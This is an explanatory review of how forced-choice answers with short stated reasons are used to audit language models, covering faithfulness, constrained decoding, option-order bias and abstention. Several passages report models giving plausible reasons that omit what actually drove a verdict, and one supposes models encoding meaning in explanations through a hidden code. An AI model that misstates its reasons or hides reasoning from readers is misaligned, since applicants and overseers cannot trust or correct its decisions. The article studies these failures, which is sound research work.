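# Forced-choice answers with short stated reasons as measures of how language models reason

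## A verdict, a short reason, and what they are taken to show

Researchers and auditors often use a short test to learn how a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, judges a case. They describe the case, ask the model to pick one of a few fixed options, and ask it to add a sentence saying why. They then treat the pick as the model's judgment and the sentence as its reasoning.

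A fictional loan application shows the parts. A bank gives the application to a model, and the model returns this record:

`{"verdict": "deny", "reason": "High debt relative to income."}`

The *verdict* is the option the model chooses, here "deny". The *stated reason* is the short text that accompanies it, from one word to a few sentences long. The question is a *forced choice* because it allows only "approve" or "deny", so the model cannot ask for another payslip or say the case is too close to call. The layout with its two named fields is an *answer schema*, written here in JSON, a plain-text format that programs read easily. Some developers only request the schema in the prompt, while others enforce it through *constrained decoding*, in which the software blocks every token that would break the layout.

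Now suppose someone rewrites the application in a more formal style, keeping the income, debts and requested sum the same, and the verdict changes to "approve". A controlled change like this, made to see whether the verdict changes, is a *counterfactual edit*. The *basis of a verdict* is the set of factors that would have changed the verdict if they had been different, so writing style is part of the basis of this denial. Debt may be part of it too, but nobody has yet tried the application with smaller debts. An applicant who trusts the stated reason will start paying off a credit card, even though a more formal application would have been enough to get the loan.

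The case is made up but plausible. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, list writing formality among the influences that earlier researchers found models had left out of their explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests models acting as loan officers for such omissions.

### Why people use the format

Forced-choice answers are attractive mainly because they are quick to score. A program can check the verdict against an answer key, whereas a page of free discussion needs a human reader or a second model to work out what the answer was. Fixed options also make different models easier to compare. Siegel and colleagues asked 75 models from 13 families for a label and an explanation, and ran each of the 41 instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) under 20 combinations of prompt settings, which produced too many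 answers to mark by hand.

Their paper also notes that simple text matching can extract the verdict from any model's output. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token would show how close a verdict was, but companies do not always release them for proprietary models. Even with an open model, they are awkward to extract when the verdict comes late in the answer.

Software can act on a model's verdict and reason as well as score them. For example, a bank's system can read "deny", send the letter and file the reason. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) see such explanations as useful for auditing and debugging automated decisions, and for helping the people affected contest them. But they caution that nobody can safely act on an explanation that misdescribes the decision.

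### Three inferences from one record

Readers of the loan record may conclude that the verdict is correct, that it expresses a stable judgment, or that the reason describes how the model reached the verdict. These are separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Whether the verdict is correct depends on the bank's lending rules, or on whether borrowers like this one repay. The model's stated reason cannot settle that. If the model turned the applicant down for clumsy prose but the applicant really is a poor risk, the verdict is right and the stated reason is misleading. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can also give a wrong answer with an accurate account of what led to it. If the model misread a debt of 4,000 as 40,000, "high debt relative to income" would accurately describe why it rejected the applicant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable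 NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against using human-supplied correct answers to test explanations, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

A model's verdict may not be stable. The same model can return different verdicts on identical input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues collect evidence that spacing, capital letters or a missing comma can alter an answer. If the model denied this loan in 55 runs out of 100 and approved it in 45, a single record of "deny" would not show how close the split was.

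The same problem affects the counterfactual edit. If the verdict changes after one rewrite, the cause could be chance or some incidental feature of the new wording. An auditor has to run both versions many times, try several formal rewrites, and compare the approval rates before attributing the change to formality. The loan example assumes that someone has done this and still found a difference.

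Even when a model's verdict is correct and completely stable, the stated reason may or may not describe how the model reached it. The inference from the stated reason to how the model reached its verdict is the hardest to check.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often confused. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a short stated reason, a workable definition of faithfulness is how accurately the reason describes the basis of the verdict, because an outsider can investigate that basis with counterfactual edits.

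"High debt relative to income" is a highly plausible reason, since lenders do turn people down for it and a loan officer would accept it, but it is at best partly faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly separates plausibility from faithfulness by defining plausibility as an explanation's power to convince, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was right.

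Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but have low faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A less convincing explanation would have made the judge more cautious.

They argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They say that checking whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not help either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though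 the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

Language models can easily produce plausible reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this to training on an enormous range of human text, followed by training on human feedback, which rewards coherent answers. Refused loans are often explained in terms of debt and income, so a model could give that reason from the association alone, whatever caused this particular verdict.

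Siegel and colleagues report a real case much like the loan example. They asked the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct whether a short text supported the statement "An older man is outdoors". The text described a man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, and its explanation included the remark that he could be sweeping inside. The researchers then changed "building" to "greyish building" and asked again in a new run. This time the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the text supports the statement, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The model used the sweeping to justify both verdicts, and its second explanation did not mention "greyish".

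Faithfulness comes in degrees. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines it as how closely the real causal effect of each concept in a question on the model's answer matches the effect that the model's explanations imply. In the loan example, an auditor would vary debt, income, employment and writing style in turn, record how far each one shifts the verdict, and count how often the reasons present each as a cause. The match is lower if style has a strong effect that the reasons never mention, or if the reasons often mention employment when changing it makes no difference.

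No five-word reason will score perfectly on such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information and call strict faithfulness a "unicorn", so they ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, leaving out a factor that reverses the verdict is a serious failure.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have argued that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare inputs with outputs and ignore the model's inner workings. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that if changing the input changes the output, this shows that the reasoning process depends on that input in that context.

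The reply seems right, and it shows that the reason given for denying the loan is incomplete, but it does not show how the writing style affected the decision. Informal prose might have counted against the applicant directly, or it might have led the model to treat the same debts as more alarming. In the second case, the remark about debt would describe a real step toward the denial but omit what caused that step.

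### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues (2024) also distinguish two senses of "faithfulness". *Explanatory faithfulness* requires that the explanation reflect the model's decision process. *Causal faithfulness* also requires that the prediction depend on the text of the explanation.

A verdict can depend only on text that precedes it. The loan record is *verdict-first*, so the model produced "deny" before the sentence about debt, and that sentence cannot have contributed to the denial. It could still describe the denial accurately, as a person can when explaining a decision afterwards. A *reason-first* schema puts the reason before the verdict, which makes causal faithfulness possible but does not guarantee it. Many recent models also generate *hidden reasoning*, text that comes before the formatted answer and is usually left out of the scored record. The verdict may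 then depend on a long passage that the auditor never sees, whichever field comes first.

To test explanatory faithfulness, the auditor edits the application and checks whether the new reason mentions whatever changed the verdict. To test causal faithfulness, the auditor edits the reason instead. If the loan record put the reason first, the auditor could replace the sentence about debt with "Steady income and no missed payments" and let the model continue to the verdict. If the model still denies the loan, the verdict did not depend much on the original sentence.

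Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. First, more capable models may solve more tasks without writing out any steps, so there may be little dependence to find on those tasks. Second, dependence alone does not make an explanation informative, because a model might use words differently from humans, through gradual drift in meaning or through a hidden code that training happened to reward.

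The loan case suggests a more ordinary way for a stated reason to cause a verdict without revealing what influenced it. Suppose a reason-first model reads the informal application, writes "high debt relative to income" because of the informal style, and then denies the loan because of what it has just written. The stated reason caused the verdict, but an applicant reading it would learn nothing about the influence of style.

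### The human precedent

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed studies in which people explained their choices, and added several new studies. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

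Another of their studies is more like the loan case. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated her and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of her intelligence, −0.31 for how much they liked her, and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility.

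A separate group, who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone, did about as well as the participants on every rating, reaching 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used shared theories about what causes what. When the culture has a good theory, as it does for judging intelligence, people's reports are accurate even without access to their own mental processes.

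In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered that the failures came largely from poor questions. On their model, people can report information they attended to and still hold in short-term memory. Reports are therefore good when people think aloud during a task or recall a specific episode straight afterwards. When people are asked about something they never attended to, or how they would have acted in other circumstances, they have to infer an answer. In one card-sorting experiment Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also endorse an older observation that a spoken protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

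This dispute applies only partly to language models. Ericsson and Simon relied on a theory of human memory, and there is no comparable theory for a model's stated reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made the prediction. If they are right, even what a reason includes needs independent checking.

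Two of the checks that psychologists used carry over quite directly to language models. The first is to infer from many decisions which factors a judge actually weighed. Nisbett and Wilson describe studies that did this with stockbrokers and clinicians and compared the results with the weights they said they used. For a language model, the counterpart is the *revealed driver*, the attribute that best explains a verdict according to a statistical model fitted to many of the language model's choices.

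The other check compares a report with an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Wilson counted a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than that guess. For models, the nearest measure is the *simulatability gain*, which is how much reading a model's stated reason improves predictions of its other verdicts. In the loan example, someone who knew only that a bank had refused the loan might well have guessed debt, so a report that named debt would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

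## How an answer schema changes the verdict

The bank's answer schema requires the model to write "approve" or "deny" in a named field. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a model reaches the same verdict in JSON as it does at the end of a paragraph. If the layout can turn a denial into an approval, then the layout, like the applicant's writing style, is part of the basis of the verdict.

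### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the draw. As *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the software tracks how much of the schema the output has filled, works out which tokens the schema allows next, sets the probabilities of all the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. It then draws a token and repeats these steps until it draws the one that ends the answer.

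Suppose the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the loan record's verdict field, and gives "refer" a probability of 0.5, "deny" 0.3 and "approve" 0.2. The schema allows only "deny" and "approve", so the software removes "refer" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5. This raises "deny" to 0.6 and "approve" to 0.4. The finished record does not show that "refer" was originally the most probable word.

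The filter, usually called a mask, checks only whether the schema allows the next token. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete a valid answer after that token. As a result, masked answers can differ sharply from the answers the same model gives when it happens to follow the schema without a mask.

Suppose a model begins its verdict with "approve" 60% of the time and with "deny" 40% of the time. After "deny", it correctly closes the field 90% of the time. After "approve", it does so only 10% of the time, because it usually adds a condition that the schema has no place for, such as "if the applicant supplies another payslip".

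The schema allows both first words, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. If the software draws "approve", the mask blocks the condition and forces the closing quotation mark. The bank's system therefore records an approval in 60% of runs.

If the same model writes 100 records without a mask, 60 begin with "approve" and 40 with "deny", but only 6 of the approvals and 36 of the denials follow the schema. Discarding the invalid records, which statisticians call *conditioning* on a valid whole answer, leaves 42, of which 6 (about 14%) are approvals. The model, prompt and schema are the same as before, but the approval rate has dropped from 60% to 14%.

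A formula in Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, shows where the gap comes from. Let Z be the total probability of the legal tokens at one step. The mask divides the original probability of a whole answer by the product of the Z values along that answer's own path:

`P_mask(answer) = P(answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)`

A valid "approve" has an original probability of 0.06. The mask changes probabilities only at the closing quotation mark, where Z is 0.1, so it raises the probability of "approve" to 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. For "deny", the result is 0.36/0.9, or 0.4. Conditioning instead divides both original probabilities by the same number, 0.42. The mask thus gives the largest boost to the verdict that the model was least likely to finish in the required form.

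Neither figure is clearly the model's judgment, because masking turns conditional approvals into unconditional ones and conditioning discards them. Discarding invalid records and retrying is easy when 42% of records are valid but impractical when valid records are very rare. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that exact sampling from the conditional distribution is intractable in general. Most software therefore masks token by token, although several groups have built approximations to conditional sampling.

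A mask can also force a model to continue from an unfamiliar sequence. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 and the model is about to write "89,000". The schema allows only digits, so the mask blocks the comma. Numbers that break off at that point are rare in the model's training data, and it may continue with "890000", which fits the schema but is ten times too large.

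### Instruction, mask and room to reason

Asking for a verdict in JSON can change two things besides the mask. The prompt now includes a format instruction, which shifts the model's probabilities before any mask applies. The model may also write less before it gives its verdict. If it would otherwise have worked through the applicant's income in ten lines, it may reach a different verdict when it has to give one almost at once.

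The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared three degrees of restriction. In the strictest, the software enforced JSON; in the next, only the prompt asked for a format; and in the loosest, the model answered in ordinary language and a second step converted the answer into the required format. Models performed almost the same in the loosest version as they did without restrictions, apart from a few conversion errors. Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats may hurt tasks that need a lot of reasoning but can help with classification. On a set of medical diagnosis questions, for instance, Gemini 1.5 Flash did markedly better with enforced JSON, perhaps because limiting the possible answers reduced errors in selecting one.

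The second half of that conclusion is less well remembered than the first, but it is more relevant to forced-choice verdicts. These verdicts are a form of classification, although a loan decision may also need some arithmetic.

In *Say What You Mean*, a blog post for .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software, Kurt rejected the claim that such formats lower performance. According to Geng and colleagues, he blamed the reported losses on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues later criticized earlier studies more broadly, saying that they often reported effects in only one direction and used weakly controlled comparisons.

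Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the mask. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four that companies offer only through an online interface. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. Each model answered freely and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formatted answers had a reasoning field before the answer field, so the models could still write out their steps.

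On the three reasoning tasks, the open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it to 55.7%, so about four of the six lost points came from the request alone. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but recovered none of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues also examined 72 combinations of model, task and format separately. They found a statistically significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without the mask.

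Requiring an answer format could lower the models' performance even on multiple-choice questions. Both the science questions and the logic puzzles were multiple-choice, yet the results differed widely. Only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant change on the science questions, against 28 of 48 on the puzzles, nearly all of them losses. The science set was smaller, with 198 questions against 500, so it was less likely to reveal a small loss. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that a format lowers performance most when the answer depends on a long chain of steps.

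Three of the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored between 1.2 and 2.5 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models avoid the loss because of special training or greater general ability, and they warn that four models from three companies are too few to generalise from. Still, the result counts against the view that structured answers inevitably damage reasoning.

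A mask can also greatly reduce accuracy by itself. When the software enforced XML, the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, one of those resistant models, fell by 59 points in mathematics. The model skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the model's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

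Their evidence about lost room comes from answer length. Among roughly 110,000 pairs, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71%, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the text most, with or without the mask. Overall, about a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text were wrong in a format. The net loss was only four to six points, so many wrong answers must have become right. Not all of these reversals are due to the format, because the researchers drew one answer per question with the randomness setting at 1, and two free answers would also have disagreed sometimes.

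A schema can sometimes help a model reason before it answers. On the logic puzzles, 16% of one model's free-form answers were quick guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented these. Another model tended to start by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. The JSON format made it reason in order first, and its score rose.

### Why studies of the mask disagree

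Geng and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They mainly studied the speed and reliability of constrained-decoding software, but also tested its effect on accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered three kinds of problem in JSON with a reasoning field, first without the software and then with four different constrained-decoding programs. No program lowered its score. The best raised it from 50.7% to 54.0% on joining the last letters of words, from 52.6% to 55.9% on tracking swapped objects, and from 80.1% to 83.8% on school arithmetic.

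These gains are compatible with the losses in *The Format Tax*. The baseline already asked for JSON, so any damage from that request affected both sides of the comparison. Tam and colleagues had compared answers in JSON with answers in ordinary prose, whereas Geng and colleagues compared JSON answers with and without software enforcing the layout.

Scoring creates a second source of disagreement. In the example with the conditional approvals, suppose that "deny" is the correct verdict. The same mask then looks helpful, harmless or disastrous, depending on how the researcher treats answers that break the schema:

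| Scoring rule | Correct without mask | Correct with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers count as wrong | 36% | 40% |
| The first word counts, even in an invalid answer | 40% | 40% |
| Only valid answers count | 86% | 40% |

A bank that rejects malformed records and asks the model again corresponds to the last row. Lee and colleagues' scoring was closer to the second row, since they searched the text for the answer if a program could not read the formatted version. For mathematics, they eventually used another language model as the judge because automatic extraction kept missing correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. That change alone reduced the average measured loss in mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6.

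Nguyen and colleagues used the strict rule in the first row, and counted correct JSON as wrong if the model had wrapped it in a Markdown code block, because the prompt had not asked for one. On school arithmetic, Gemma2-9B scored 0% when it wrote JSON without a mask and 86.7% with a mask that enforced the format and restricted the answer to a whole number. The 0% score was due to formatting, since only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs were readable under the rule. The model scored 82.9% without a mask when it could reason freely before writing a short JSON answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, which already produced readable JSON 98% of the time, the same kind of mask raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

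They also prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the required format stay fixed. In their formula, no Z can exceed 1, so dividing by the Z values cannot lower the probability of a correct answer. The proof holds under its assumptions that the schema allows the correct answer and that a correct answer in the wrong layout counts as an error. The first row of the table is consistent with the result, but the result guarantees nothing for the bank in the last row.

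The schema can also contain information about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish *format constraints*, which enforce only the layout, from *validity constraints*, which rule out impossible answers. On the last-letter task with four names, Llama3-8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% with or without a format constraint, but 71.0% when the constraint also required exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". The four-letter requirement rules out that answer.

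A list of permitted verdicts is a validity constraint too, and for simple cases it may change very little. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left three models' scores unchanged and raised the fourth's by 0.2 points, because the models almost always gave one of the two words without it.

When the mask banned the two words that the prompt had requested and accepted only alternatives such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The researchers present this as encouraging, since most verdicts stayed the same despite the new vocabulary. The drop is also a concern for auditors, because if a prompt asks the model to "approve or deny" and the schema accepts only "accept" or "reject", the mismatch may change some of the verdicts.

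Small models can do much worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared requesting JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that allowed only the answer. Across three models with fewer than two billion parameters, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, leaving 89% of outputs valid but wrong. The size of the drop also depends on scoring. If only valid outputs can count as correct, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

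Enforcing the schema reduced accuracy most on two-step arithmetic problems. When the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it, the models got 32.2% of these right, but only 3.3% were both right and in the required layout. With the schema enforced, accuracy fell to 5.3%. Perhaps the models had been using text outside the schema to work out the answer, which enforcement prevented. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, still did better with enforcement across the whole set of tasks, because it had produced such poor JSON without it.

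Ray's most troubling result came when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct turned meeting requests into calendar entries, 200 with the schema enforced and 200 without. All the entries were valid in both conditions, but enforcement cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 incorrect entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes.

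This result is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that a mask can never make a correct answer less likely, even though the schema allowed both 30 and 180. The proof concerns one exact sequence of tokens, whereas a correct calendar entry can take many forms, with different spacing or field order. If the mask excludes the form the model would normally use, the model has to continue from an unfamiliar beginning, much as in the example of the missing comma. Ray does not test this explanation, but he does find that SmolLM2's accuracy varies with the software that applies the mask, which suggests that implementation details matter. An auditor who wants to repeat a test therefore needs to record the masking software as well as the model and the schema.

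### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If much of the damage comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate them. In two-step answering, the model first responds in ordinary prose to a prompt that doesn't mention a format. A second call then gives it that response and asks it to put the answer into the schema. Tam and colleagues had already used this arrangement as their loosest condition.

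Lee and colleagues found that two-step answering recovered most of the accuracy lost to formatting in a single pass. Compared with single-pass formatting, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and significantly worsened it in 2. On mathematics, Qwen3-32B went from about 7 points below its free-form score to about 2 points above it. But Nemotron3-nano remained about 7 points below its free-form score on the science questions. Better schema descriptions and worked examples in the prompt left most of the loss in place.

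Hidden reasoning offers the same separation within one call. Turning it on significantly improved results in 43 of the 72 combinations and significantly worsened them in 11. The format seems to affect the hidden text very little. The models wrote similar amounts of it for a given question whether or not they had to format the answer, and at most 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting. This may be why a schema that disrupts a model without hidden reasoning can do little harm to the same model when it reasons first.

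Nguyen and colleagues tested a single-pass version, in which the model reasons without restriction until a trigger token switches on the mask for a short final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens, whereas a second call roughly doubles the token count. On the last-letter task, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside masked JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned first, which is almost the same as its score with two calls. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON.

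Ray's results agree, though they rest on less evidence. In a small trial, four models scored 26.8% with enforced answer-only JSON, 36.5% with JSON that included a short rationale, and 40.7% when they reasoned before the answer was formatted. Ray also reports no loss from late formatting in a calendar test, but there an ordinary program repackaged answers the model had already given, so accuracy could not have changed.

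When a second model call repackages a free-text answer to fit the schema, it can change the answer. Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher on the science questions with two-step answering than in free text. A faithful copy could not have raised the score, so the second call must have either supplied choices that the first had left unclear or corrected some of them. This helps in an exam, but in an audit the formatted verdict may not be the one the first response supported. An auditor can check by keeping both texts, but the schema can still force a change. If the first response reads "approve, if the applicant supplies another payslip" and the schema accepts only "approve" or "deny", the second call has to drop the condition or reverse the verdict.

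## What a forced choice can and cannot reveal

Even when the answer schema does no harm, a verdict is subject to measurement error. A model may write "approve" because the prompt lists it first, or because it has no way to answer that the file is incomplete. An auditor needs to know how large these errors are before considering the stated reasons, since a reason that cites debt cannot explain a denial caused by the order of the options.

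### Option order and labels

Suppose a model chooses between P and Q many times. It picks P in 80% of runs when P comes first, and in 40% when P comes second. The average, 60%, is the order-balanced preference, and order moves the result 20 points either way. An auditor who tested only with P first would report strong support for P, while one who tested only with Q first would report a majority for Q.

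*Counterbalancing*, which means showing each order equally often, cancels the order effect in the average but also hides it, because rates of 100% and 20% also average to 60%. An auditor should report both rates. With 50 runs in each order, the 60% still has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Asking the question more times in a single order shrinks that margin but does not reduce the order effect. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever of the two was option A. A thousand runs in just one order would have looked like a firm preference for whichever item was option A. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes this worse because the model then nearly always repeats its most probable answer, so each extra run adds almost no information.

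Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the car when the alternative was $1,000 and the money when it was $10,000, whichever option came first. They conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when they have to choose. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes a model's other choices much easier to predict. But a fixed bias towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide close choices and be outweighed in the others. GPT-4o might slightly favour the car over $3,000 and still pick A in both orders because the bias is stronger than the preference.

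In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Because A was also the first option, we can't tell from these results whether the models were responding to the letter or the position. An auditor can find out by listing B above A in half the runs. Mazeika and colleagues also tried other labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and found that two OpenAI models ranked outcomes similarly under each. The high correlation across many outcomes suggests that the labels had little effect on the overall rankings, but individual close verdicts could still flip.

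Changing how a survey question is presented can shift a language model's answers more than people's average answers vary between countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five models. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the option's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the shifts in the models' answers were often larger than that.

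Forced choices may reveal little about a model once researchers correct for the effects of option order and labels. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers moved towards uniformly random choice when they adjusted for these effects.

### When the model cannot decline

A model that is free to decline might answer A 20% of the time and B 10%, and decline the other 70%. If a token mask blocks the refusals, A's share rises to 20/30, or 67%, so the recorded answers favor A two to one. A model that would have answered A 60% of the time and B 30%, and declined 10%, would produce the same split under the mask.

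The 67% is also right only if the blocked refusals split in the same proportions as the answers. If the prompt only forbids declining, the model could choose whichever option comes first every time it would have declined. Support for A could then be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

Refusals to choose on this scale were common in earlier models. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which offers four levels of agreement and no neutral option, but did not insist on a choice. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant did so only 76% of the time. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only 6 were outright refusals to respond.

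Researchers had to press models for valid answers, and Röttger and colleagues found that the type of pressure mattered. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt raised the number of valid answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop complying. Both versions of GPT-4 resisted every variant.

Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues tested the same countries, GPT-4o again favoured some over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

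Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to the forced-choice format. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. They could answer that the neutral option just lets it give the socially approved reply. The experiment can't establish which reading is right. It shows that the ranking describes what GPT-4o chooses when it must choose, and that readers shouldn't expect the same ranking when it can abstain. If a bank accepts only "approve" or "deny" from the model, the forced-choice ranking may be the relevant one.

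Offering a way out does not ensure that a model will use it well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain, and also asked how confident they were. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a penalty, λ, which the prompt stated. If c is the probability of being right, answering earns on average:

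`c − (1 − c) × λ`

This is positive only when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above about 9% if the penalty is 0.1, 91% if it is 10, and 99% if it is 100.

The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

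When the researchers applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence, every model's score on that exam improved. They take this as a sign that the models had useful information but failed to act on it. However, every improved score at these penalties was still below zero, the score a model would have earned by never answering. The gain shows that the models answered far too often, but it is weaker evidence that their confidence was informative. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 points, depending on the model.

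A low abstention rate is poor evidence that a model was confident in its verdicts. Models that almost never abstain on exam questions may still abstain constantly on questions about the value of lives, so an auditor has to test the option to abstain on the kind of case at issue.

### First-token probabilities and written answers

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can get its answer from a single step instead of running the question many times. The usual method compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the first token of the reply, and records the most probable letter as the answer. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.06 and "B" 0.04. First-token scoring records A, even if the model would nearly always write "Sure, I would choose B".

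The method made sense for earlier systems. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that some could only output a probability for each option, while others followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Models trained to converse, however, often open with a pleasantry or explain why they will not answer.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first token with the written answer in six such models, using 414 questions about public issues. The two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement but not all of it. On a general knowledge test, the smallest model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens.

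A formatting example in the prompt could also distort the first token. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C in about 85% of cases, although its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

These are old models, and the gap was already smaller in larger models. Researchers still disagree about which method to prefer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares several ways of obtaining closed survey answers, on the premise that the best one may depend on the survey and the model. *GYROval* cites a test of ten models in which Shen and colleagues found substantial selection bias under every scoring method. The most robust method was sequence perplexity, which measures how predictable the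 whole text of each option is to the model, although earlier work had favoured free-text generation.

If software will act on what the model writes, the written verdict is the one to audit. The auditor can also use probabilities to estimate how close the verdict was, if they are read at the point where the model actually gives it.

### Forced and open-ended answers about values

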